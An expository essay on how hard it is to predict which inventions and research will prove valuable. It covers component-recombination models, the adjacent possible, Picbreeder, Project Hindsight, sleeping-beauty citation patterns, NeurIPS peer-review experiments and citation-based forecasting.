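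Later inventions can also reduce the value of earlier ones. Communication satellites looked promising until the 1980s, when optical fibres began to offer huge and reliable capacity on the ground. Someone who had correctly predicted every improvement in satellites would still have overestimated their importance.

### Components that change places

In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016), Fink, Reeves and colleagues built a simple model of why an invention's value changes as others arrive. In their model, a product is a set of components, and a fixed recipe book lists every set that works. People can make a product only if they have all its components. A component's usefulness is the number of products they can make with it.

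Suppose that component A is used in 10 products that each need one other component, while B is used in 100 products that each need four others. Each of the other components exists so far with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Each of A's products can then be made with probability $p$ and each of B's with probability $p^4$, so the expected number of products that can be made is $10p$ for A and $100p^4$ for B.

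| Share of other components that exist | Products makeable with A | Products makeable with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 41 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The ranking flips when $10p = 100p^4$, which means $p^3 = 0.1$, or $p \approx 0.46$. Somebody who compares A and B when a fifth of the other components exist will find A more than twelve times as useful. That is correct at the time, but it gives the wrong ranking for the end of the table. B needed complements that did not exist yet, just as number theory needed computers and networks, and neural networks needed graphics chips.

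Even a forecaster who knew every recipe would have to predict how fast $p$ will rise. A is still the better bet if $p$ reaches 0.4 by the date being forecast, but B is better if it reaches 0.6. The comparison also depends on whether the complements arrive separately. If the four complements in each of B's recipes always arrived together, B would have an expected $100p$ products and would be ahead from the start.

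Fink and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let $\bar u(n,s)$ be a component's average usefulness in products with $s$ components when people have $n$ components altogether. If $n$ is large compared with $s$, then

$$\bar u(n',s) \approx \bar u(n,s)\left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^{s-1}.$$

If a cook triples the number of ingredients in a kitchen, the number of two-ingredient recipes the cook can make with salt should roughly triple, but the number of eight-ingredient recipes with salt should grow by a factor of $3^7$, or 2,187.

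They applied the model to 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. With all 381 ingredients available, cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801. With only a third of the ingredients, cocoa appears in 89 recipes and cayenne in 43. Cayenne recipes use 10.6 ingredients on average, compared with 7.2 for cocoa recipes, so a cook with few ingredients is more likely to be missing one that a cayenne recipe needs.

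Such reversals were rare for letters, fairly common for ingredients and very common for software tools. A letter that is useful in a game of Scrabble is nearly always useful in the whole language, but the tools that help a young software firm most are quite different from those that help an experienced one.

Fink and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the next component. A short-sighted collector takes whatever is most useful now, while a far-sighted one takes whatever will be most useful later. In cooking, the short-sighted collector could make about twice as many products at first, but later the far-sighted one could make twice as many. In software, the short-sighted collector could make about ten times as many at first, but the far-sighted one still overtook it. An onlooker might attribute the far-sighted collector's later success to luck, because its early choices had looked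 useless.

Fink and colleagues claim that people can predict some reversals from the products they can already make. They took the 597 recipes possible in the small kitchen, sorted them by number of ingredients, and used the formula to project to the full kitchen. They predicted 3,569 recipes with cayenne and 1,485 with cocoa, which is the right order, although both figures are less than half the true ones.

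The forecast also depends heavily on a single recipe. Of the 3,569 predicted cayenne recipes, 2,187 come from one eight-ingredient recipe that happened to be makeable in the small kitchen. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would have been 1,382, and cocoa would have stayed ahead. Most of the information about which components will matter later is in complex products, which people with few components have hardly seen.

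Real inventors face a harder task than the cook. Fink and colleagues simulated the order in which people acquire components from the three finished catalogues, so they did not test the model on a dated history of invention. They also counted every product equally, whether a minor sauce or a staple food. The recipe book never changes, so the model leaves out any component nobody has conceived.

### The adjacent possible

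The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for what is one step away from what already exists. It includes everything people could make by slightly modifying or recombining what they have. Whenever somebody makes one of these things, more things become possible to make, so the adjacent possible grows.

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this into a model with coloured balls in an urn. The urn stands for everything that is currently possible, and the sequence of draws stands for what actually happens. It starts with some balls of different colours, and each turn follows the same rule:

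1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with $\rho$ extra balls of that colour.
3. If this colour has never come up before, also add $\nu+1$ balls, each of a brand-new colour.

The second step makes popular things more popular. The third makes each novelty open up new possibilities. If $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the number of different colours $D$ seen after $N$ draws eventually grows as

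$$D(N) \sim N^{\nu/\rho}.$$

With $\nu=1$ and $\rho=2$, for example, a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law, and they see it in texts, where the number of different words grows more slowly than the text's length. The urn also reproduces Zipf's law, which relates how often an item occurs to its popularity rank. With the same settings, a colour far down the ranking occurs about a hundred times as often as one ranked ten times lower.

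Tria and colleagues found both patterns in texts, people's music listening, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people attach to web pages and photographs. Related items also came in bursts. After listening to a song by one artist, people played another by the same artist soon afterwards much more often than in a randomly shuffled version of the data. To reproduce the bursts, Tria and colleagues needed a second version of the urn, in which each draw makes related colours more likely to come up next.

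Other urn models might fit the data without assuming that the set of possibilities grows. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) discusses an older model by Fred Hoppe, in which new colours appear but do not trigger others. The number of colours in that model grows only logarithmically, which is too slow for Heaps' law. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) raises the possibility that every colour was in the urn from the start. A fixed stock must eventually run out, but if it were large enough, nobody's records would be long enough to show that it was fixed. Tria and colleagues could observe what people did but not what had been possible, so they say only that their results are consistent with Kauffman's idea.

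If the urn is roughly right, even a forecaster who could see the whole adjacent possible would miss most of the novelties that appear over a long period. Take $\nu=1$ and $\rho=2$ again, and suppose that 1,000 colours have come up so far. The urn then holds about 1,000 more that nobody has drawn. After a hundred times as many draws, about 10,000 colours will have come up, 9,000 of them new. At most 1,000 of those were in the urn at the time of the forecast, so the forecaster would miss at least eight of every nine. The forecaster could still predict the total number of colours quite well, because the growth law does not depend on what the colours are.

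The missed colours would not necessarily be the most important ones, since colours that enter the urn early have longer to build up copies. Most of the novelties in the data are new only to the person who encounters them, like a song that millions of others have already heard. Tria and colleagues left out how people modify and combine ideas, and called modelling this "an important open problem".

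An idea can be too far ahead of the existing technology. Nobody could have made video sharing work, for example, when home internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second, however clearly they had imagined it.

### Steps that do not resemble the goal

Many of the steps towards a distant invention may not yet be possible. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think that, for ambitious goals, even choosing present steps that seem to lead closer usually fails. They argue that the steps to a great result seldom resemble it, so people who judge each step by its resemblance to the goal will reject the ones they need.

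Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* as a community for evolving pictures together. A visitor picks the most appealing images from a computer-generated set, and the program produces slightly altered offspring from them. Anyone can continue from an image another visitor published. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years.

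One picture was a convincing skull, which appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The users who selected them were not trying to make a skull, and nothing in the early pictures suggested one.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could find such images again by aiming for them. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and used the same program to generate and alter the pictures. The only major changes were that the computer favoured whichever images most closely matched the target, and each generation had 150 candidates instead of 15. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

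| Target image | Generations needed on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 on the website. Successful runs also produced needlessly complicated results. The computer's crescents needed about 20 mathematical functions on average, while the original needed 7, because the search had matched the target bit by bit without finding its underlying pattern.

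Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would only make the computer do worse, so a bad measure doesn't explain its failure. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so with a more accurate measure the computer would have been even more likely to reject them.

But the comparison is still unfair to searching with a goal. The website's users had thousands of chances to find something interesting, whereas the computer had to find one particular picture. Most results of a long chain of chance events would be hard to repeat. Woolley and Stanley accept that the skull appeared only once, but reply that the website is valuable because it steadily produces good images of some kind. This is a fair defence of exploring without a goal, but it doesn't show that people with goals do badly. They also report that visitors who arrive wanting a butterfly or a flower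 tend to fail, which is more relevant, though it is an observation and not a controlled test.

The experiment also tested a very crude way of pursuing a goal. An engineer who wants to build a bridge works out which parts she needs and plans how to get each one, rather than choosing materials by how much they look like a bridge.

The Apollo programme is the usual example of such planning. President Kennedy announced in 1961 that the United States should land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. Many of the intermediate products, such as fuel pumps and heat shields, looked nothing like a Moon landing, but engineers knew why they needed them.

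Stanley and Lehman's argument can still hold despite this objection if Apollo was close to the adjacent possible. By 1961, people had already built large rockets, digital computers and a spacecraft that carried a man into orbit. In terms of the earlier example, $p$ was high, and engineers could name most of what was missing. A government that set the same goal in 1861 would not have known that it needed a computer. On this view, a directed programme can succeed when its planners can list the missing complements.

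People may decide afterwards that every success was close and every failure was far away. The 1964 panels, for example, thought fusion power was within reach. A better test would be to ask planners before they start whether they have all the knowledge they need, and then check whether they were right. The US Department of Defense came close to running this test in the 1960s.

### Tracing successes backwards

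The Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what it had got for the money. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams looked for technology that earlier equipment with the same purpose had lacked, then traced each piece back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events, all from after 1945.

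Sherwin and Isenson concluded in *Project Hindsight* that the improvement from one generation of weapons to the next came largely from many innovations working together. The study's teams found 100 to 150 contributions in most systems and never thought they had found them all. Only 10% of the innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system, usually 10 to 20 years before. This figure probably exaggerates how new the innovations were, because the teams counted only technology missing from the earlier system, and its designers would already have used many of the good ideas available to them. Still, predicting the later weapon would have required foreseeing dozens of small advances and how they would fit together.

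Even the people about to build a system could not always tell what was missing. Development of at least three of the systems, a guided missile called Bullpup, the C-141 aircraft and the Lance missile, began after officials were assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. The project's timelines showed that these assurances were wrong. For Lance, about 41% of the events occurred after development had started. The report attributes this to engineers extrapolating from experience, which they have to do more for more advanced systems. All three projects still produced working systems, so a project can succeed without having every complement at the start if the gaps are small enough to fill during development.

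Project Hindsight was controversial for a different reason. It found that 61% of the events had aimed at the needs of a specific system, and it credited very few to basic research without a practical goal. Basic research directed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Many scientists feared politicians would conclude that undirected research was a waste of money. The final report warned against this conclusion, saying it was unlikely that anyone who only wanted a smaller amplifier, and knew nothing of the physics of electrons in solids, could have invented the transistor.

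The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded by commissioning a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules. The study followed events as far back as the 1850s and found that about 70% of them were research with no practical mission, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). Such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

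The studies disagree partly because they looked back over different lengths of time. If undirected research often takes more than 20 years to reach a weapon, a study that looks back only to 1945 will miss much of what went into a weapon of the early 1960s. However, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes that Project Hindsight's timelines already contain fewer events more than five years before development began, which suggests that a longer search would have added few. But counting events treats them all as equally important, and one of the few that Project Hindsight credited to basic science was the transistor, which changed nearly every later weapon.

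The choice of innovations mattered at least as much. Missiles and aircraft were established technologies that engineers were improving, whereas the video recorder and the contraceptive pill were new kinds of product and probably closer to basic science. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that TRACES can't refute Project Hindsight because the two studied different things. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, goes further and accuses the Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit the Department's results.

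In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, the medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps complained that the scientists who answered Project Hindsight had all analysed examples they had picked themselves. To avoid doing the same, Comroe and Dripps asked physicians and surgeons to name the most important advances since 1945 in treating heart and lung disease. Open-heart surgery topped nearly every list.

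Comroe and Dripps then worked backwards, asking what somebody had to learn before each step was possible. A surgeon can't open a heart for long without a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood. John Gibbon began working on one in 1934, the year that pure heparin, a drug that stops blood clotting, became available. Without such a drug, blood would have clotted in even the best pump. A student named Jay McLean had discovered heparin while studying a substance that makes blood clot, and the chemists who later purified it wanted it for physiological experiments. After one of his patients died of a blood clot in the lung, Gibbon wanted a machine that would let him remove such clots, and he wasn't thinking of open-heart surgery either.

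Comroe and Dripps listed 25 bodies of knowledge behind open-heart surgery, including blood typing, anaesthesia, X-rays and antibiotics. For all ten advances, they listed about 150, which they linked to some 3,000 scientific reports, and they planned to analyse the 500 most important. *From bedside to bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2010) reports that, in the published results, 41% of the essential articles were not clinically oriented and 62% of the key ones came from basic research.

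Missing inventions don't fully explain some delays. Between 1902 and 1910 Alexis Carrel developed nearly every technique of modern blood-vessel surgery. He published in English in leading journals and won a Nobel Prize in 1912, but surgeons made almost no use of his work until the 1940s. Heparin, blood banks and antibiotics all came after his experiments, which may account for some of the wait. He also said that organ transplants would have to wait until biologists understood why the body rejects foreign tissue. But physiologists had been reviving cats and dogs by pressing on their chests since 1878. The method required only a pair of hands, yet nobody applied it to people until 1960.

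In 1987 the critic Richard Smith called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborns and concluded that the published method was neither repeatable nor valid. Their replacement used a Delphi survey to choose five advances and publication databases to trace the research behind them. By this method, only 2% to 21% of the research was basic, and it preceded the advances by about 17 years.

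Different definitions partly explain the gap between 62% and 21%. Grant and his colleagues classified each paper by the journal it appeared in, so a basic discovery in a clinical journal would count as clinical. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) quotes Grant as saying that he had come to believe this measure was "too crude". The time lags are a little more consistent. Despite their different subjects and definitions, these studies all found important contributions that took nearly two decades or longer to prove useful.

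Asking doctors to choose the advances removed one bias, but these studies all still began with successes. A forecaster needs to know how likely each kind of research is to succeed. Suppose that scientists carried out 10,000 basic research projects and 1,000 applied ones, and that 62 of the basic projects and 38 of the applied ones later proved essential. A historian working backwards would find that 62% of the essential projects were basic. But a funder picking a project at random at the time would have had a 0.6% chance of choosing an essential one among the basic projects and a 3.8% chance among the applied ones. To find the real proportions, researchers would have to start with all the work of a given year, including the work that never proved useful, and follow it forwards.

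## Can peer review or citation data pick out the ideas that will last?

Citation databases let researchers track all the papers from a given period, including those that led nowhere. Because the ideas already exist, these studies test whether anyone could have recognized, at publication or soon after, which papers others would come to depend on. Nearly all of them measure importance by citations, so they leave out methods that are widely used but rarely cited.

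### Sleeping beauties

Most papers get their citations within a few years or not at all. A sleeping beauty is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years before many people do. Researchers used to look for such papers by setting limits, such as a minimum number of years with few citations, so their results depended on the limits they chose. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the limits with a score called the beauty coefficient.

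Let $c_t$ be a paper's citations in year $t$ after publication, and let $t_m$ be its peak year. Draw a straight line $\ell_t$ from the citations in year 0 to those in the peak year. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual citations, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The beauty coefficient is the sum:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t=c_0+\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t.$$

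Suppose a paper gets 0, 0, 1, 2 and 20 citations in its first five years.

| Year | Line | Citations | Gap | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The first paper has 23 citations and a coefficient of 20.5. A paper with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 citations in successive years has 50 in all, but it scores 0 because it follows the line exactly. The coefficient measures how late and how suddenly the citations came, not how important the paper is. It is also no use for forecasting. At the end of year 3, the first paper's peak was 2 citations and its coefficient was 1, and it reached 20.5 only after the burst in year 4.

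Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century, each with at least one citation. The scores tail off smoothly, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The top 1%, more than 220,000 papers, scored above 33. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

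Whether this makes delayed recognition common is partly a matter of taste. Ke and colleagues call it "not exceptional", while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it "more or less rare". Both descriptions fit a smooth distribution, and *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that anyone listing sleeping beauties has to choose a cut-off. Long waits are unusual, though. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) recalls his earlier finding that when almost nobody cites a paper, its chance of revival falls steeply the longer this lasts.

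Of the fifteen highest-scoring papers, seven are in chemistry, five in physics, two in statistics and one in metallurgy. Physics, chemistry and mathematics are also well represented in the top 0.1%, which includes papers in surgery and internal medicine too. Many of these papers seem to have become useful only after a complementary advance. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide in 1958, and citations rose sharply around 2007, three years after physicists found a practical way to make graphene, a single sheet of graphite.

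The new readers often come from another field. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study in an anthropology journal of how a small social group split in two. It drew little notice for about thirty years, until Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his data to test a computer method for finding communities in networks, and other network scientists adopted it as a standard test. A reviewer in 1977 could not have predicted this use without also predicting network science.

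An idea can be valued even when the paper behind it is rarely cited. The statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper has one of the highest scores, with a revival dated to 2002, but by then people had used principal component analysis, the method usually traced to that paper, for decades. Some of the late burst probably reflects a new habit of citing the original. The result also depends on whose citations are counted. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one coefficient from citations in papers and another from citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between them, which means the papers that inventors were late to cite were mostly different from the ones that scientists were late to cite.

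### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers usually have to approve a paper before anyone can cite it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers make that decision. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 of these and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 37.5%.

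People were upset that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. This figure is uncertain because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would survive a rerun between 38% and 64%.

In 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. In nearly half of the replies to a follow-up survey, senior reviewers said that the disputed paper was a borderline case and that there was no real disagreement.

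That explanation doesn't work for the papers judged best. The committees agreed reasonably well on which papers to reject, but barely at all on which were outstanding. When they chose papers for talks and other special attention, one committee picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common. Random selections of those sizes would share about one.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores themselves. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

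$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the part on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is how generous this reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model gave a variance of 1.28 for the shared part and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once one corrects for generosity, then, half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share. Authors are no more united. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their own joint papers was better.

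Two committees could agree perfectly without being right, for instance if both judged papers by counting their references. So Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate the results.

| Papers | What reviewers had rated | Correlation with later citations |
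|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Overall quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Likely impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected that appeared elsewhere | Overall quality | 0.22 |

The first correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. The last is real but weak, since at 0.22 the scores account for about 5% of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They suspect confidence had the strongest correlation because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which others also find easier to use.

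Their conclusion is a little too hard on the reviewers. Nearly all accepted papers have high review scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most points, because almost all of them are tall. Still, the conference did reject important work. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, and there are other well-known cases in AI.

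### What medical journals turned away

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. On average, the editors' decisions looked sensible. For example, manuscripts they rejected without review later drew fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the set, 12 of them without review.

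The 14 rejections are weak evidence that the journals were prejudiced against the very best papers, because the journals accepted only about 6% of what they received. If they had chosen manuscripts at random at that rate, they would have rejected all 14 with a probability of $0.94^{14}$, or about 42%. The rejections also provide no evidence that the journals could recognise the very best papers.

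Other studies have found that rejected papers tend to be cited less. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, manuscripts rejected by one journal received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked papers rejected by a social simulation journal. Those published in other journals averaged 14 citations, compared with 34 for the papers that the journal itself published.

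These findings are compatible with Siler's, because editors can do much better than chance and still reject most of the papers that later become influential. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 20 of which will become very influential, and has room for 60. Its editors accept 6 of the 20 and 54 of the other 980. One in ten of the accepted papers will then be influential, compared with about one in 67 of the rejected ones. But the editors will still have rejected 14 of the 20 influential papers, because they had to reject so many manuscripts.

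Siler and his colleagues suspected that the exceptional papers did badly in peer review because they were unconventional. The summary in EASE's *B* (2016) describes a trade-off in which methods that raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting outstanding work. Citation counts can't show whether the 14 papers were unconventional or just specialised, so someone would have to read them closely to find out.

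Theodora Bloom, executive editor of *The BMJ*, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) that her journal's research editors look for work that may change clinical practice and interest many readers, and don't try to select papers for their future citations. A trial could change how doctors everywhere treat a disease yet be of little use to other researchers. Bloom also separated two jobs that people lump together as peer review. Specialists check whether the authors did the work properly, while editors decide what will matter to their readers. In 12 of the 14 cases, the editors consulted no outside specialist.

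This is a good defence for medical journals but a weaker one for NeurIPS, which told reviewers to consider whether other people were "likely to use these ideas or build on them". NeurIPS also asked them separately whether each paper might have a major impact, and the correlation of 0.16 comes from those answers. The two committees' answers to that question had a correlation of only 0.27 with each other. When experts did try to predict influence, they did only slightly better than chance.

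### Forecasts from early citations

Perhaps it is easier to wait a few years and see how other scientists respond. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model for this purpose from three assumptions. Papers that already have many citations are more visible and so attract more, which network scientists call preferential attachment. Interest in any paper fades as newer work absorbs its ideas. And papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how novel and important the community finds them. From these assumptions they derived a paper's total citations $t$ years after publication:

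$$c(t)=m\left[e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1. For each paper, $\mu$ sets when the citations arrive, $\sigma$ sets how spread out they are, and $\lambda$ is the relative fitness. The constant $m$ is about 30, the typical length of a reference list. As time passes, $\Phi$ approaches 1, so a paper's lifetime total is $m(e^\lambda-1)$, which depends only on its fitness. The total is about 52 citations for a paper with $\lambda=1$ and about 192 for one with $\lambda=2$.

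To test the model, Wang and colleagues estimated the three numbers for physics papers from the 1960s, using each paper's first five years of citations, and then projected its citation count to year 30. The actual count fell within the model's range of uncertainty for 93.5% of the papers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster can capture more outcomes by widening the ranges, and most papers receive few citations after the early years anyway.

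Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks tried to repeat the analysis. In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), they reported enormous errors for about 15% of papers, those whose estimated fitness, $\lambda$, was above 10. At $\lambda=10$ the formula gives some 660,000 lifetime citations. They found that a paper's early citations alone were a better estimate than the model's. In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's inventors answered that the errors came from overfitting, which is fitting a model so closely to a few noisy data points that it follows the noise. They wrote that standard techniques prevent this, and that the model predicts better than early citations with or without them. The two sides therefore contradict each other about whether the model without these techniques does better than early citations alone.

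Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, extended the test to 50 years. They gave several models the first ten years of citation data for 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, and sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. Over a third of the papers were in the group whose citations came earliest, and the best forecast for these was that nobody would ever cite them again. The model of Wang and colleagues worked well for the next group too. It did worst on the group whose citations came latest, with an average error of about 40%. Only 8% of the papers were in that group, but about 60% of them were among the most cited tenth.

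Reia and Fontanari conclude that early citations are essentially worthless for judging which papers will be highly cited, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The groups looked alike after two years, but after ten the late group already had the highest median. However, the study included only papers with at least ten citations in the first five years, about a fifth of what the journals published. This threshold excluded true sleeping beauties, so the problem is probably worse than the study's 40% suggests. Wang and colleagues had already conceded that their model can't handle delayed impact, such as the surge in citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks forty years after publication.

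Because citations are so unevenly distributed, a model that is right about nine papers in ten can still be wrong about most of the influence if the tenth is extremely highly cited. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) mentions that Göttingen University once did well in an international ranking because of a single paper of this kind.

In their 2017 review, *Data-driven predictions in the science of science*, Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra arranged famous discoveries by how far existing knowledge had led people to expect them. Gravitational waves were near the expected end, since theory had predicted them and physicists had built detectors to look for them, and antibiotics were near the unexpected end. Clauset and his colleagues thought that data on past publications could help predict citation counts and careers but would do little to predict the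 unexpected discoveries. They also worried that funders who acted on such predictions would favour work that resembled past successes, which would help make the predictions come true. They suggested that supporting a varied population of scientists might produce more discoveries than trying to pick the winners.

### Growing topics

A funder may not need to know which paper will matter if it can tell which topic will grow. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, used citation links to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 small research communities. They then forecast which communities would increase their share of world publications by more than 8% a year over the next three years. Each community's score combined four standardised indicators:

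$$0.292\,(\text{stage})+0.473\,(\text{youth of papers})+0.100\,(\text{shift to newer references})+0.113\,(\text{papers in top journals}).$$

"Stage" is highest for a community whose share of publications is at its peak in the year of the forecast. In effect, the formula predicts that young, rising topics will keep rising.

Klavans and colleagues judged their method by a standard from a US intelligence research programme, which required at least a third of the forecasts to be right and at least half of the fast-growing topics to be among them. Among communities with 20 or more papers a year, the method met this standard in six of nine broad fields. In computing, 43% of the topics it picked in 2014 had grown exceptionally by 2017, and its picks included 64% of all the topics that grew that fast. About 5% of computing topics did so, which means its picks were right about eight times as often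 as random picks would have been. It did worst in a field that includes law, politics and economics, where 20% of its picks were right.

Eight of the method's ten top choices in computing succeeded, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. The two failures were "appliance load monitoring" and the energy efficiency of mobile networks. However, when Klavans and colleagues included the smallest communities, the method missed the pass mark in every year. They also chose the four weights using forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 test was not entirely independent, though four weights can't overfit such a large sample by much. For many other years, they had sorted papers using later citations, a form of leakage, and they rightly put less trust in those results.

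This is the best forecasting record in the section, but it has a short horizon and an easier task, because a topic must already exist before it can be scored. The top forecast that Klavans and colleagues listed from 2018 was generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI models to produce realistic images, which were already the subject of 964 papers that year. A funder can use this kind of trend extrapolation to see which existing topics researchers are moving toward, but can't use it to find the paper that will start a new one.

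### Luck in the market for ideas

Some of the difficulty may come from chance rather than poor judgement. If people cite what others have cited, a small early lead gained by accident can grow. Imagine two equally good papers with one citation each. Each new author cites one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. In this model, known as a Pólya urn, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one paper will end up with more than three-quarters of the citations. No reader could work out which one by studying the papers.

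Nobody can rerun the history of science, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar for pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. It assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", which all began with the same songs and no downloads. These visitors could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

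Different songs came out on top in different worlds, so success didn't depend only on the songs. Popularity was also more unequal in the eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. "Lockdown," by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

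Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and his colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while those in between could have almost any outcome. NeurIPS reviewers similarly agreed on which papers were weak but could not rank the good ones.

The analogy with science is imperfect. A teenager choosing a free song loses nothing by following the crowd, but a chemist whose method doesn't work will find out in the laboratory, and decades of such tests may correct an unlucky start. Still, if the mechanism operates in science at all, it limits how well anyone can predict citations from the contents of a paper. Luck after the review would then explain some of the low correlations at NeurIPS. Such luck affects which of several good papers gets the credit more than whether the underlying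 idea survives, so how much later work depends on an idea may be somewhat more predictable than citations are.

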